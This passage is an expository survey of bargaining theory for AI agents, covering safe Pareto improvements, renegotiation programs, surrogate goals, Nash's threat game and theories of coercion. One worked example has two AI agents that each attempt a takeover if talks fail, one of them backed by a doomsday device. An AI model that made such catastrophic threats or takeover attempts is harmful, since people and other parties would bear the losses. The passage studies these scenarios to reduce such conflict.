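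Since the impossibility result covers both the desert and the 100 units, it might seem to explain why demand conflicts are harder to fix than threats. It doesn't, because it also applies to Alice's threat against Bob. Suppose they choose at the same time, Alice whether to make a binding threat of negative advertisements and Bob whether to give in to threats:

| | Bob's policy is to give in | Bob's policy is to refuse |
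|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens** | 400, −300 | −100, −500 |
| **Alice makes no threat** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Neither player has a strictly dominated action, so all of these outcomes could occur. Two of the payoff pairs, (400, −300) and (0, 0), are Pareto-optimal, because Alice can't get more than 400 and can improve on (0, 0) only at Bob's expense. A token game would have to leave both pairs unchanged, so Bob would still lose $500 whenever he refused and Alice carried out her threat.

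The surrogate goal gets around this in the same way as the commissions did, because Bob's agent doesn't have Bob's own payoffs.

Payments don't reliably help with threats either. In the ransom example, paying moves 100 from the target to the kidnapper, so the total payoff is 0 both when the target pays and when the kidnapper makes no threat. These two outcomes have the highest total, and each side's payoff differs between them, which rules out an SPI. In the advertising dispute, the market is worth $100 more to Alice than to Bob, so the total is highest when he leaves. An SPI with payments exists, but it can benefit only Alice. Bob's payoff when he gives in, −300, lies between his other two, so none of his payoffs can change, including the one he gets if he refuses and she carries out her threat.

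## Programs that renegotiate when their demands collide

Token games and payments can make a clash less harmful only if both sides first agree to the same scheme. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study a remedy that each side can build into its own bargaining program. The program makes the same demand as before, but if the demands clash, an added routine tries to replace the conflict with a better outcome. They ask whether a party that maximizes its expected utility, given its own forecast of the other side, would choose to add this routine.

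### Three meeting times

Two people each tell an AI assistant to arrange a meeting between them. Three slots are free, and the two meet only if both assistants name the same one. They have different favourites, but either would rather meet at any of the three times than not at all. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Player 2 names slot 1 | Player 2 names slot 2 | Player 2 names slot 3 |
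|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 names slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 names slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 names slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

DiGiovanni and colleagues call this the Scheduling Game. The players submit their assistants' programs at the same time. Each program can read the other's code before naming a slot, so a program might name slot 1 unless the other is bound to name slot 2.

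The players can still fail to arrange a meeting. Suppose a stubborn program always names its owner's favourite slot, while a yielding program does so unless the other program is stubborn, in which case it names the other player's favourite. Player 1 has some reason to expect a yielding program from Player 2, since it never clashes with a stubborn one and still gets slot 2 when Player 1's program names it. If Player 1 thinks Player 2's program is yielding with probability *r* and otherwise stubborn, a stubborn program is worth 3*r* to Player 1. Always naming slot 2 is worth 1, so a stubborn program is better when *r* is above 1/3. If Player 2 reasons in the same way, both submit stubborn programs, which name different slots, and both players get nothing.

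### The program line by line

A renegotiation program contains a default program, which is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted, and a renegotiation function. The function takes any outcome and returns one that is at least as good for both players. It can't change anyone's payoff from an outcome that is already Pareto-optimal, so it matters only when the defaults would waste something. The program has eight lines:

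1. Line 1 checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program.
2. If it is, line 2 works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. Line 3 applies both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome and compares the results.
4. If the results match, line 4 plays this player's part in the improved outcome.
5. If they don't match, lines 5 and 6 play this player's part in the default outcome.
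6. If the other program doesn't renegotiate at all, lines 7 and 8 let the default respond to it as usual.

Suppose both players keep their stubborn defaults, and both renegotiation functions return slot 3 whenever the defaults clash. Each program detects that the other is a renegotiation program and computes that the defaults would name slots 1 and 2. Because these clash, both programs name slot 3, and each player gets 1 instead of 0.

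The programs do all this before either names a slot, so they never clash. Player 1 also keeps the chance of a better deal. If Player 2's default had been to give way, the programs would have found a meeting at slot 1 when they ran line 2, and they would have kept it.

### When each player prefers to renegotiate

Let *p*₁ be the program that Player 1 would otherwise submit, *f*(*p*₁) the same program with the routine added, and *U*₁ Player 1's payoff. The first main result is that

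*U*₁(*f*(*p*₁), *p*₂) ≥ *U*₁(*p*₁, *p*₂)

for every program *p*₂ that Player 1 thinks Player 2 might submit. Because this holds against each possible program, it also holds on average, whatever probabilities Player 1 gives them. There are three cases. If Player 2's program doesn't renegotiate, Player 1's default responds to it as before. If it renegotiates but proposes a different improvement, both programs fall back on their defaults. If the proposals match, Player 1 does at least as well as before and possibly better.

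The first two cases assume Player 1 is certain that, when the programs don't renegotiate with each other, Player 2's program treats *f*(*p*₁) exactly as it would treat *p*₁. A program that punished other programs for having a renegotiation routine would break this assumption. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider such punishment implausible, because a renegotiation program acts just as its default would towards programs that don't renegotiate.

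But a program could break the assumption by accident. In the paper's version of the example, the yielding program gives way only if the other program's code is exactly "always Slot 1". Taken literally, it would not recognize the same demand inside a renegotiation program, so it would name slot 2 and Player 1 would get 0 instead of 3. Programs therefore have to check how another program behaves, not just whether its text matches exactly.

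The routine may also make no difference to a player's expected payoff, so DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that an indifferent player will choose to renegotiate.

### Offering several outcomes

Slot 3 resolves a clash only if both players propose it. If Player 1's function turned clashes into meetings at slot 1 and Player 2's turned them into meetings at slot 2, the proposals would not match and the players would get nothing. Aliceland and Bobbesia faced the same problem when each favoured a different SPI.

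A second version of the program reduces this problem by letting each player offer a set of outcomes. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. Player 1 might offer slot 1 and every outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either player. If Player 2's set includes slot 1, they meet then. If Player 2 instead offers slot 2 and every outcome that is no better than slot 2 for either player, the best outcome the sets share is slot 3.

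The players also need to use the same selection rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, because a player can reach any result it could get under one rule by offering a different set under another. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare choosing a shared rule to agreeing on a programming language.

The second main result concerns each player's worst payoff among the Pareto-optimal outcomes:

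*m*ᵢ = min *u*ᵢ(*a*), taken over all Pareto-optimal outcomes *a*.

Here slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them are Pareto-optimal, so *m*₁ = *m*₂ = 1. Under the paper's assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees both players at least these amounts if both use such a program. Slot 3 gives each player exactly 1.

To see why, suppose that Player 1's program would otherwise end in a clash worth 0 to each. Player 1 can add to its set all the outcomes that give Player 2 exactly 1 and Player 1 at least 1, which run from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Player 1 gains if Player 2 accepts one of them, and nothing changes otherwise. Player 2 would get 1 from any of them, the same as by giving in and meeting at slot 1, so the offer doesn't make holding out more profitable than giving in. Player 2 can likewise add the outcomes from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The two additions have only (1, 1) in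 common, so the programs can always meet there.

Player 1 should not offer slot 3 to every program. Suppose Player 2's program would have accepted a lottery with a two-thirds chance of a meeting at slot 1 and otherwise no meeting, which is worth 2 to Player 1 and 2/3 to Player 2. If Player 1 had also offered slot 3, the selection rule might have picked that instead, leaving Player 1 with 1 rather than 2. The set of outcomes Player 1 offers must therefore depend on the other player's program, and include slot 3 only where Player 1 would otherwise have done worse. The selection rule must also be consistent, meaning that adding outcomes both players like at least as much as the old result can't leave either of them worse off.

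The players are guaranteed no more than this. Tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give each player an average of 2, twice as much as slot 3. But if Player 1 is almost certain that Player 2 will accept slot 1, also offering the coin toss might only lower Player 1's payoff from 3 to an average of 2. If both players reason this way, they end up at slot 3.

### How much the guarantee is worth

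The guarantee helps a party only if a clash would be worse for it than giving in completely. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, where two countries dispute a territory worth 100 and a war costs each of them 50. They could divide the territory in any way, including giving all of it to one side, so each country's worst Pareto-optimal payoff is 0. The same calculation for the disputes in earlier sections gives very different results:

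| Dispute | Each side's payoff from a clash | Guaranteed minimum | Gain for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three meeting times | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Territory worth 100, costly war | −50 | 0 | 50 |
| Alpha and Beta, claims of 60 or 40 only, war | −100 | 40 | 140 |
| Alpha and Beta, any division, war | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| Alpha and Beta, any division, no war | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fearon's two states | 30 | 0 | 0 |

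The theorem doesn't guarantee Fearon's states a peaceful settlement, because each expects $30 from war and would rather fight than hand over the whole $100. Their programs might still find one. The theorem does guarantee that programs of this kind prevent mutual annihilation if both sides would rather yield to any demand than be destroyed. Renegotiation therefore protects more reliably against catastrophic conflict than against ordinary wars and strikes.

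### Why not just back down?

A program that simply backs down after a clash encourages the other side to demand more, as DiGiovanni warns and the 60/40 game showed.

In the Scheduling Game, Player 2 gets 1 by conceding slot 1. If Player 1's program backs down after a clash, Player 2 does better by insisting on slot 2, which gets it 3. If both players use renegotiation programs with slot 3 as the fallback, a clash leads to slot 3 instead of slot 2, and insisting gets Player 2 only 1, the same as conceding.

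Player 2 hasn't lost anything by provoking it either. Against a stubborn program with no fallback, insisting would have earned Player 2 nothing. Suppose Player 2 thinks Player 1's default will give way with probability *y*. Without the fallback, insisting is worth 3*y*, so it beats conceding, which is worth 1, only if *y* is above 1/3. With the fallback, insisting is worth 3*y* + (1 − *y*) = 1 + 2*y*, which beats conceding if there is any chance that Player 1 will give way.

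### A safety net can raise demands

The same thing can happen to Alpha and Beta. When they could claim only 60 or 40 and both randomized, each averaged 40 units, however bad a collision was. Suppose a renegotiation program gives each of them 40 after a collision. If they go on claiming 60 as often as before, their average rises to about 44.4 units at *d* = 0 and 42.2 at *d* = −100. But with a fallback of 40, claiming 60 can never do worse than claiming 40. If both therefore always claim 60, they collide every time and get 40 each. They no longer risk a war, but their average payoff is back to 40 because they collide more often.

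In a threat conflict, the target could end up worse off than before. In the earlier ransom example, the Pareto-optimal outcomes are a paid ransom, worth 100 to the kidnapper and −100 to the target, and no threat, worth 0 to each. The guaranteed minimums are therefore 0 for the kidnapper and −100 for the target. If the target refused to pay, renegotiation could raise the kidnapper's payoff from −20 to 0 and the target's from −500 to −100.

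The kidnapper would then lose nothing if a threat failed, so any chance of payment would make a threat worthwhile. A target that pays one time in ten would previously have deterred this kidnapper, but with the fallback it would face a threat every time and lose 100 whether or not it paid. The target should join such an arrangement only if the kidnapper will make no more threats than it would have made otherwise.

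#### Descending counteroffers

Yudkowsky proposed a related procedure in 2013, and *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* discusses its weakness. Each side first proposes the outcome it considers fair. If the other side rejects that proposal, the proposer makes a series of counteroffers, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side too. In Yudkowsky's example, a party first offers 100 to each side, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other, and then 96 and 98. Two parties with different ideas of fairness should eventually reach an outcome that both have offered. That outcome will waste some value, but less than a conflict would.

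Suppose Alpha and Beta each think they are owed 60 of the 100 units and use these step sizes. Alpha offers to keep 60 and give Beta 40, then 58 and 39, then 56 and 38, while Beta makes the mirror-image offers. Their offers meet at 20 each. Starting with a greedier claim of 70 would have halved Alpha's payoff to 10 and left Beta with nothing.

A variant by Armstrong wastes less. Each counteroffer is exactly as good for the other side as the one before, so Alpha offers 60 for itself and 40 for Beta, then 58 and 40, and so on until the two sides meet at 40 each. If Alpha had started at 70 and 30, it would still have ended with 40, but Beta would have got 30.

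Under either version, a party can't gain by exaggerating what it considers fair once both have agreed to the procedure and the other side's offers are fixed. Macé and colleagues note that Yudkowsky's procedure guarantees the same minimum as theirs if both sides use it. Yudkowsky didn't show, however, that each side would want to use it.

#### Friendly and Clippy

DiGiovanni imagines a negotiation between Friendly, an AI that shares human goals, and Clippy, an AI that does not. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if the two have no fallback, and doesn't expect a conflict to harm it much. If Clippy agrees to the descending counteroffers, Friendly will know that the two can avoid the worst conflict and may demand more. Clippy therefore refuses to take part.

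In the 60/40 game with *d* = 0, suppose Clippy claims 60 and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Friendly will claim only 40. Without a fallback, Clippy expects 0.9 × 60 = 54. With a fallback of 40 and no change in Friendly's behaviour, it would expect 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58, so it would join. But if the fallback leads Friendly to always claim 60, Clippy gets only 40. Clippy should join only if it thinks the chance that Friendly will claim 60 with the fallback is below 30 percent.

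Clippy may be overconfident, as DiGiovanni suspects, but its mistake would still prevent the agreement. Friendly could try to reassure Clippy by committing not to demand more if Clippy joins than if it stays out. This commitment is harder to verify than most. Friendly may have spent a long time deciding what to demand, and Clippy would need to know what Friendly would have decided if it had held different beliefs about Clippy. Friendly might also treat Clippy's decision to join or stay out as evidence about how Clippy will bargain, and adjust its demand accordingly.

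### Two conditions on demands

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, published in April 2026, describes two ways to state what Clippy might require. Both names are provisional:

- **Participation independence** means that an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence** means that an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known, before choosing them, that the other side would not take part.

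An agent can meet the first condition but not the second. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60 percent whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known the other side would stay out. It demanded more from the start because it expected a safety net, as Bob might have done if he expected Alice to accept his surrogate goal.

Renegotiation programs automatically meet the first condition in the setting that DiGiovanni and colleagues study, because the players choose their programs independently and each program makes its default demand whether or not the other one renegotiates. This gives Clippy a reason to join. If Friendly's program will claim 60, Clippy can't lower that claim by staying out, and it would get nothing instead of 40 if it also claimed 60. Participation independence and the paper's assumptions about beliefs are together enough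 to make both sides prefer an SPI.

It does not stop Alpha and Beta from always claiming 60 because they expect a fallback. Only foreknowledge independence rules that out. DiGiovanni says the exact argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is less clear, although some researchers think it is important. One advantage is that it protects an agent whose counterpart refuses to use SPIs. If the counterpart claims 50, an agent that also claims 50 reaches a deal, while one that has raised its claim to 60 gets into a conflict that its renegotiation routine can't soften.

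Programs can check the first condition by reading each other's code, which contains the default demand but doesn't show why its author chose it. To prove foreknowledge independence, an AI might have to reveal how it was trained and who made the relevant decisions, or show that an agent who didn't expect a safety net chose the demand. The Center hasn't settled which condition counterparts would insist on, and plans to look for realistic cases where the difference matters.

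### Weaknesses in the proof

The guarantee assumes that both players know all the payoffs, that each program can read the other exactly, and that every program eventually reaches a decision. The programs must also be able to recognize a renegotiation program from its code. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this setting idealized, but suggest that insights from it may apply where parties have some ability to make conditional commitments. For example, countries could pass climate laws that take effect depending on the terms of other countries' laws.

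The players must also commit independently. Macé and colleagues explain that each player has to believe that its own choice is almost no evidence about the other's, or else ignore any such evidence. This excludes some AIs that use the acausal reasoning described earlier, as well as an AI that announces its program first to influence the other side. DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the core argument doesn't seem to need independent commitments, but this still has to be checked more precisely.

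A more serious difficulty is that the theorem assumes Player 2 won't become less accommodating when Player 1 adds slot 3 to its set as a fallback. But suppose Player 1 is willing to toss a coin between slots 1 and 2, and Player 2 thinks there is a probability *s* that Player 1 would also accept slot 2 outright. Accepting the coin toss is worth 2 to Player 2. Without the fallback, holding out for slot 2 is worth 3*s*, which is better than the coin toss only if *s* is above 2/3. With the fallback, holding out is worth 1 + 2*s*, which is better if *s* is above 1/2. So if *s* is between 1/2 and 2/3, Player 2 may withdraw the coin toss because Player 1 has offered slot 3.

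DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing that the published program can be exploited in this way, because it offers its fallback to any program of the same type. The proposed fix is to offer the fallback only to programs that don't bargain harder because of it. Player 2 would then lose the fallback by withdrawing the coin toss, so would have no reason to withdraw it. DiGiovanni thinks this fix looks straightforward but has not yet formally confirmed that it works. The guarantee of 1 and 1 is therefore provisional, but the simpler result about adding a renegotiation routine does not depend on offering the fallback.

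The repair also requires Player 1 to check how Player 2's program would have behaved without the fallback. Player 1 can do this if it can run the program's code on different inputs, but an AI negotiating with a government couldn't check the government this way. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might be easier to verify, because the other side would only need to check that the AI's goals had changed and that it was making all the decisions.

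Another objection is that agents may avoid studying each other in detail, for fear of being exploited, and rely on crude facts instead. An agent that refuses to use SPIs might check only whether its counterpart uses them, and make higher demands of anyone who does. Player 1 would then be worse off for having a renegotiation routine, even though its demand hadn't changed. The assumption about punishment excludes such agents, but the theorem doesn't show that they will be rare.

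### Keeping the option open

A renegotiation program has to accept less than its original demand after a clash, so the commitment to that demand must allow for this from the beginning. If Alpha locks its successor into taking 60 percent or nothing, the successor can't accept 40 later, however good its reasons. Alpha could instead demand 60 percent with an exception for cases where Beta's program also renegotiates and hasn't raised its demand to exploit the exception.

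The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that early AIs, or the people directing them, may make crude commitments of this kind before they have thought about SPIs. They may also remove other parties' reasons to agree. If SPIs are harder to arrange once one side has committed, for example, a party could lose its chance by waiting too long. But hurrying to commit is also dangerous, as in Kokotajlo's commitment races. The Center hopes to compile a checklist of risk factors for AIs and their overseers to consult before making important commitments, but it may drop this idea if most of the risk comes from causes that a checklist can't address.

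DiGiovanni thinks AIs capable of causing a catastrophe will probably use SPIs without any special effort, but doesn't think this is certain enough given the stakes. An AI that is skilled at other tasks may not reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, and one that becomes wise later may inherit commitments made before then.

The Center therefore plans to test current models. Some tests will examine behaviour, such as whether a model recommends an irreversible commitment that would rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for such a commitment, or fails to suggest an SPI that would clearly help. Others will examine reasoning, such as whether a model misunderstands the definition even when given an explanation, rejects an SPI because it misjudges the other side's incentives, or treats a disputed question as settled. These tests will also check whether a model makes a high-stakes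 decision without looking into possible SPIs, despite having the time and tools to do so.

The tests will begin with conversations, then move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and later to more complex simulated environments. The researchers also want to see whether simple measures help, such as giving a model reading material about SPIs. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for these tests and gives a rough idea of which failures are unambiguous.

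In the April agenda, DiGiovanni gave an informal impression that current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material. Clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unclear how much researchers could learn from them about later systems. Training models to avoid these failures could also change how they bargain in general in unwanted ways, so the Center intends to target only narrow mistakes.

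## A demand enforced by a threat

A robber who says "your wallet or I'll shoot" makes a demand and a threat. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls the combination a "demand/threat". The wallet belongs to the victim, so it is clear what each would have without the threat. But a party can also use a threat to enforce its claim to something that nobody owns yet. If talks then fail, the parties lose the gains from agreement, and carrying out the threat adds further harm.

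### The doomsday device

In DiGiovanni's example, agents A and B negotiate over what values to give a successor AI. If they can't agree, each will try to take over. They submit their bargaining programs at the same time. A's program demands a 50 percent share of the successor's values no matter what. B's program demands 80 percent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 percent, so B's program triggers the device.

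To separate the losses, suppose that the successor is worth 100 in total and that the possible outcomes have these payoffs:

| Outcome | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree on an even split | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Both attempt a takeover | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| B triggers the device | −100 | −100 | −200 |

The two agents lose 300 between them in the breakdown. Failing to agree accounts for 40 of this, because they would have lost that much by fighting without the device. The other 260 comes from the device, which B added only for leverage. A would rather fight and get 30 than accept the 20 that B's demand leaves, but the device makes accepting far better for A than refusing.

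A's commitment to demand 50 percent also works as a refusal to give in to threats. If B had learned of it in time, B's best reply would have been to accept 50, and neither loss would have occurred. If B had already locked in its demand for 80 and could drop only the device, the agents would still have fought and lost 40.

A surrogate goal could protect A from the device. B might destroy something harmless instead, at the same loss to itself, and the agents would then fight over the successor as before. A would end up with 30 instead of −100, but B would still end up with −100, so the surrogate goal would prevent only half of the loss of 260. Protecting B as well requires an arrangement that both sides join, like the one between Aliceland and Bobbesia.

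Renegotiation can remove the whole 260. In DiGiovanni's version, the programs still demand 50 and 80 percent, but if the demands clash, both propose takeover attempts without any doomsday device, which leaves the loss of 40. The guarantee in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* doesn't help with that loss, because fighting is already worth more to each agent than the 0 it would get by conceding everything. To avoid it, the agents would have to agree on how to divide the successor's values, which they have already failed to do.

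B also faces the problem that Kovařík raised about the caravans. Once A knows that the worst it faces is a fight worth 30, A has no reason to accept 20.

### How a threat moves the split

The Nash demand game is the second half of a larger model. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations where threats can play a role. As *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes the model, each player first chooses a threat. Once both threats are known, each player demands a payoff. If some joint plan can meet both demands, the players carry it out. Otherwise, they carry out their threats.

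The demand stage alone has many equilibria, as the 60/40 game showed. Nash selected one by smoothing the limit on what the players can have, so that demands slightly beyond it are penalized gradually instead of failing at once. As the smoothing is reduced toward zero, the equilibria approach the Nash bargaining solution, in which the two threats set the disagreement outcome.

The result is simple if the players can pay each other. Let *S* be the largest total they can reach together, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be their payoffs if both carry out their threats. Agreement gains them *S* − *d*₁ − *d*₂. They split this gain equally, so player 1 gets

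*d*₁ + (*S* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = (*S* + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

Suppose there are 100 units to divide and neither player gets anything if they disagree. Each gets 50. Suppose instead that player 1 can make a threat that, if carried out, would leave it 10 units worse off and the other player 40 worse off. Then *d*₁ is −10 and *d*₂ is −40, and player 1 gets (100 − 10 + 40)/2 = 65, leaving 35 for the other. In general, a threat moves the split by half the difference between the harm it would do to the other player and the harm it would do to its maker, so a threat that would hurt both equally doesn't change the split.

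By this formula, B's doomsday device is useless, since it would leave both agents at −100 and so wouldn't change the 50/50 split. B can hope for 80 only because it has also committed to a demand and expects A to give way. Alice's advertisements are a much better threat. Bob's departure is worth $400 to her and costs him $300, a total gain of $100. With no threat, she would pay him $350 to go, and each would be $50 better off. The advertisements would cost her $100 and him $500, so threatening to run them shifts the settlement by $200 in her favor. Bob still leaves, but Alice pays him only $150.

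She never runs the advertisements, because nobody carries out a threat in this model. Each player knows the other's threat and payoffs, so both make compatible demands. Threats can therefore change who gets what without causing conflict, which makes them hard to detect from outside. For example, a 65/35 settlement might reflect a threat that nobody has mentioned since the talks began.

Peace requires the two demands to total no more than 100. If player 1 claims 65 because of its threat, and player 2 ignores the threat and claims 50, the total is 115 and both carry out whatever they threatened. Player 1 ends up with −10 and player 2 with −40. Together they lose the 100 units they failed to divide and another 50 from the execution of the threat.

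Players who follow this model also have a reason to arm. Suppose player 2 can make a similar threat, which if carried out would reduce its own payoff by 10 and player 1's by another 40. If both threaten, the disagreement outcome is −50 for each, and the split returns to 50/50. Each gains 15 by threatening, whatever the other does, so both threaten and neither benefits. But if they fail to agree, they now lose 200 between them instead of 100.

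#### What threats are worth

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes the players' choice of threats as a separate game, in which each player's payoff is what it would get in the settlement that the threats lead to. The total is fixed, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and each picks the threat that most improves its position relative to the other's.

*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) gives an example in which a threat leads to an unequal split. Two players can reach a total of 3, and each can guarantee itself 0 on its own. The solution gives 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, rather than the 1.5 each that their equal guarantees might suggest, because player 1 has an action that leaves it exactly 1 ahead of player 2 whatever player 2 does.

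Kohlberg and Neyman extend the solution to larger groups and use it to estimate how tempting it is for officials to extract bribes. If the output of a large number of people depends on one regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth 25 percent of the output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are worth 42 percent together. If either can approve, the two positions are worth only 8.5 percent, because an applicant obstructed by one regulator can go to the other.

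The law can also make such threats less valuable. Suppose a regulator who withholds approval for no good reason faces an expected punishment equal to a fraction *c* of the lost output. The value of the regulator's position is then multiplied by (1 − *c*)². An expected punishment equal to half the lost output cuts that value from 25 percent to about 6 percent. This works even if the applicants refuse nothing, but somebody has to be able to punish the regulator. There may be nobody who can punish a state or a powerful AI.

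### Settlements that reward threats less

Others besides Nash have proposed solutions that take threats into account. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that all the major solutions of this kind coincide for two players who know all the payoffs and can pay each other. They call this common solution the coco value because it splits a game into a cooperative part and a competitive part.

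The forum author Diffractor objects that agents who settle disputes this way have an incentive to invent ever nastier ways to hurt each other. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* gives the example of a party that acquires an option it doesn't care about but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. Under the coco value, the party with the option can demand $500 for not using it.

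Kalai and Kalai showed that the coco value is the only solution with a certain set of attractive properties, so any other solution lacks at least one of them. Diffractor would give up the principle that having more options never hurts. In Chicken, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If the driver gets a steering wheel, the opponent can reasonably ask the driver to do some of the swerving. Similarly, a party might pay to avoid a harm that the other side could not help causing, but pay nothing if the other side could easily do something else.

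#### A fallback that both sides mean

Diffractor's first proposal starts from a fallback in which each side does what is best for itself, given what the other is doing, and splits the gains over that fallback equally. Running the advertisements is never best for Alice once the talks have failed, so the fallback doesn't include them. She and Bob would each get 0 in the fallback, and she would pay him the full $350.

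More exactly, the fallback is a correlated equilibrium, in which each party follows a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and neither would gain by disobeying it while the other obeys. Computers can find correlated equilibria much more easily than Nash equilibria.

A game may have many possible fallbacks. In the ordinary Chicken game from the discussion of payments, a signal that always tells the second driver to swerve gives the first driver 5 and the second 1, and the opposite signal reverses those payoffs. Both fallbacks already reach the highest possible total, 6, so bargaining can't add anything, and whoever chooses the fallback chooses the settlement. The proposal disarms Alice but leaves the drivers with the same dispute, now over which fallback to use. A reader suggested bargaining over the fallback, then over the fallback for that bargain, and so on, until the remaining difference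 isn't worth another round. Diffractor also had no satisfactory way to extend the idea to larger groups, because what a coalition can expect depends on whether everyone else unites against it.

Another reader questioned the premise that only a best reply counts as a serious fallback. An agent that chooses a whole policy in advance may do best with a policy of going straight if the talks fail, because that policy makes the talks go well. On this view, the harsh fallback is serious. The reader also noted that the premise would give parties an incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. If Alice could come to enjoy running the advertisements, running them would become her best reply and count as a serious fallback again. The reader suggested using whatever actually happens when talks fail as the fallback, but nobody observes this for the conflicts that people avoid.

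#### Paying people what they could get anyway

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. In the simplest case, Bob can choose among several actions, while Alice can only pay him. Suppose the action he likes best is worth $41 to him, but another would produce a larger total for the two of them. Alice pays him just enough that he ends up with $41.01 by choosing the other action. The payment would stay the same if Bob also had a button that would hurt Alice, as long as he had no wish to press it for its own sake.

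When both can act, one of them takes the initiative, assumes the other will simply do what is best for themselves, and gives them just enough to cooperate. The other then collects whatever gains are left. The ROSE value averages the results over who takes the initiative.

Diffractor proved that giving the players buttons that destroy each other's payoffs doesn't change this value. Pressing a button lowers the most the two could achieve together by at least as much as it lowers what the target could get alone, so there is no more surplus to extract. But the proof covers only harm that the target suffers whatever it does. A threat commitment harms the target only if the target refuses. This makes refusing worse and leaves conceding as good as before, so the target settles for less.

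Conditional threats therefore still benefit whoever makes them under the ROSE value, though less than under Nash's formula. Diffractor gives the example of an action that would make one party $10 better off and the other $100 worse off. Under the ROSE value, the second party would pay about $10 to prevent the action, because that is all the first would gain from it. Under Nash's formula, the settlement would shift by $55. What a threatener gets under the ROSE value depends mostly on what it would gain by acting, and much less on how badly it could hurt the other party. Diffractor has since reported a different solution that provably resists conditional threats as well, but much about it remains to be worked out.

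Even if a solution of this kind were a perfect standard for settlements, each side would still have to adopt it. An agent that follows the ROSE value and one that follows Nash's solution can make incompatible demands, like Kokotajlo's two AIs with their different standards of fairness.

### Threat or claim?

A party has to know which actions are threats before it can refuse them or leave them out of a settlement. The test used so far is whether the party making the demand would act the same way if it couldn't influence the other. This test depends on the demanding party's reasons. Most philosophers of coercion since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay have focused on the target instead, according to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. They compare what the target faces after the demand with a baseline, the situation it would otherwise be in. A threat makes the target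 worse off than the baseline if it doesn't comply, while an offer makes it better off if it does.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer then depends on the baseline. Nozick used the normal and expected course of events. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected, but is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead uses as the baseline what the customers would have without the merchant's contribution. They would have no goods, so even his high price is an offer.

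Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline, which depends on what the target has a right to. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thought several baselines were useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue. The notes also mention a theory with an odd result. If Jones disapproves of Smith's watching television and Smith offers to change his habits for a fee, the theory counts this as coercion. By the test used so far, Smith makes no threat if he would watch television anyway, but he does if he started watching so that Jones would pay him to stop.

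A landlord tells a tenant to pay the rent or leave. If someone else would rent the flat, this is not a threat by the first test, as in Samin's example. If the flat would stand empty, eviction costs the landlord money and its only purpose is to make this tenant and others pay, so it is a threat by the same test, even though the lease, the law and the letter to the tenant are unchanged. On a moral baseline, it may not be a threat in either case, because the tenant has no right to live there for free. A tenant who believes that the landlord raised the rent illegally would disagree.

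**Punishment.** Prison is expensive, and a state that imprisons thieves only to deter theft is making a threat by the first test. If it imprisons them because they would otherwise go on stealing, it has a reason that doesn't depend on deterrence. In forum debates about refusing threats, some people accept that deterrent punishment is a threat and conclude that it wouldn't work on sufficiently clever people. Others answer that the state will punish such people anyway to encourage the rest to obey, so a clever person should take the law seriously. One participant considered separating threats from legitimate deterrence on moral grounds, but rejected this because decision theory is supposed to work for agents with any values.

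Two countries claim a valley worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. If war would cost the first country 20, fighting is worth 30 to it, so it is in the same position as Fearon's states and its ultimatum is not a threat. If war would cost it 60, fighting is worth −10, and the same ultimatum is a threat. The second country may not know the first country's cost, so it can't tell whether it has been threatened. Even if it knew, the two might disagree about the baseline. One might use the valley's current occupation, and the other a border that an earlier war erased.

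Wertheimer's view that different questions call for different baselines works well for a court, which can pick one baseline and impose it on both parties. Two countries with no court above them each pick their own, and each has an incentive to pick the baseline that makes the other the aggressor.

### When each side calls the other the extortionist

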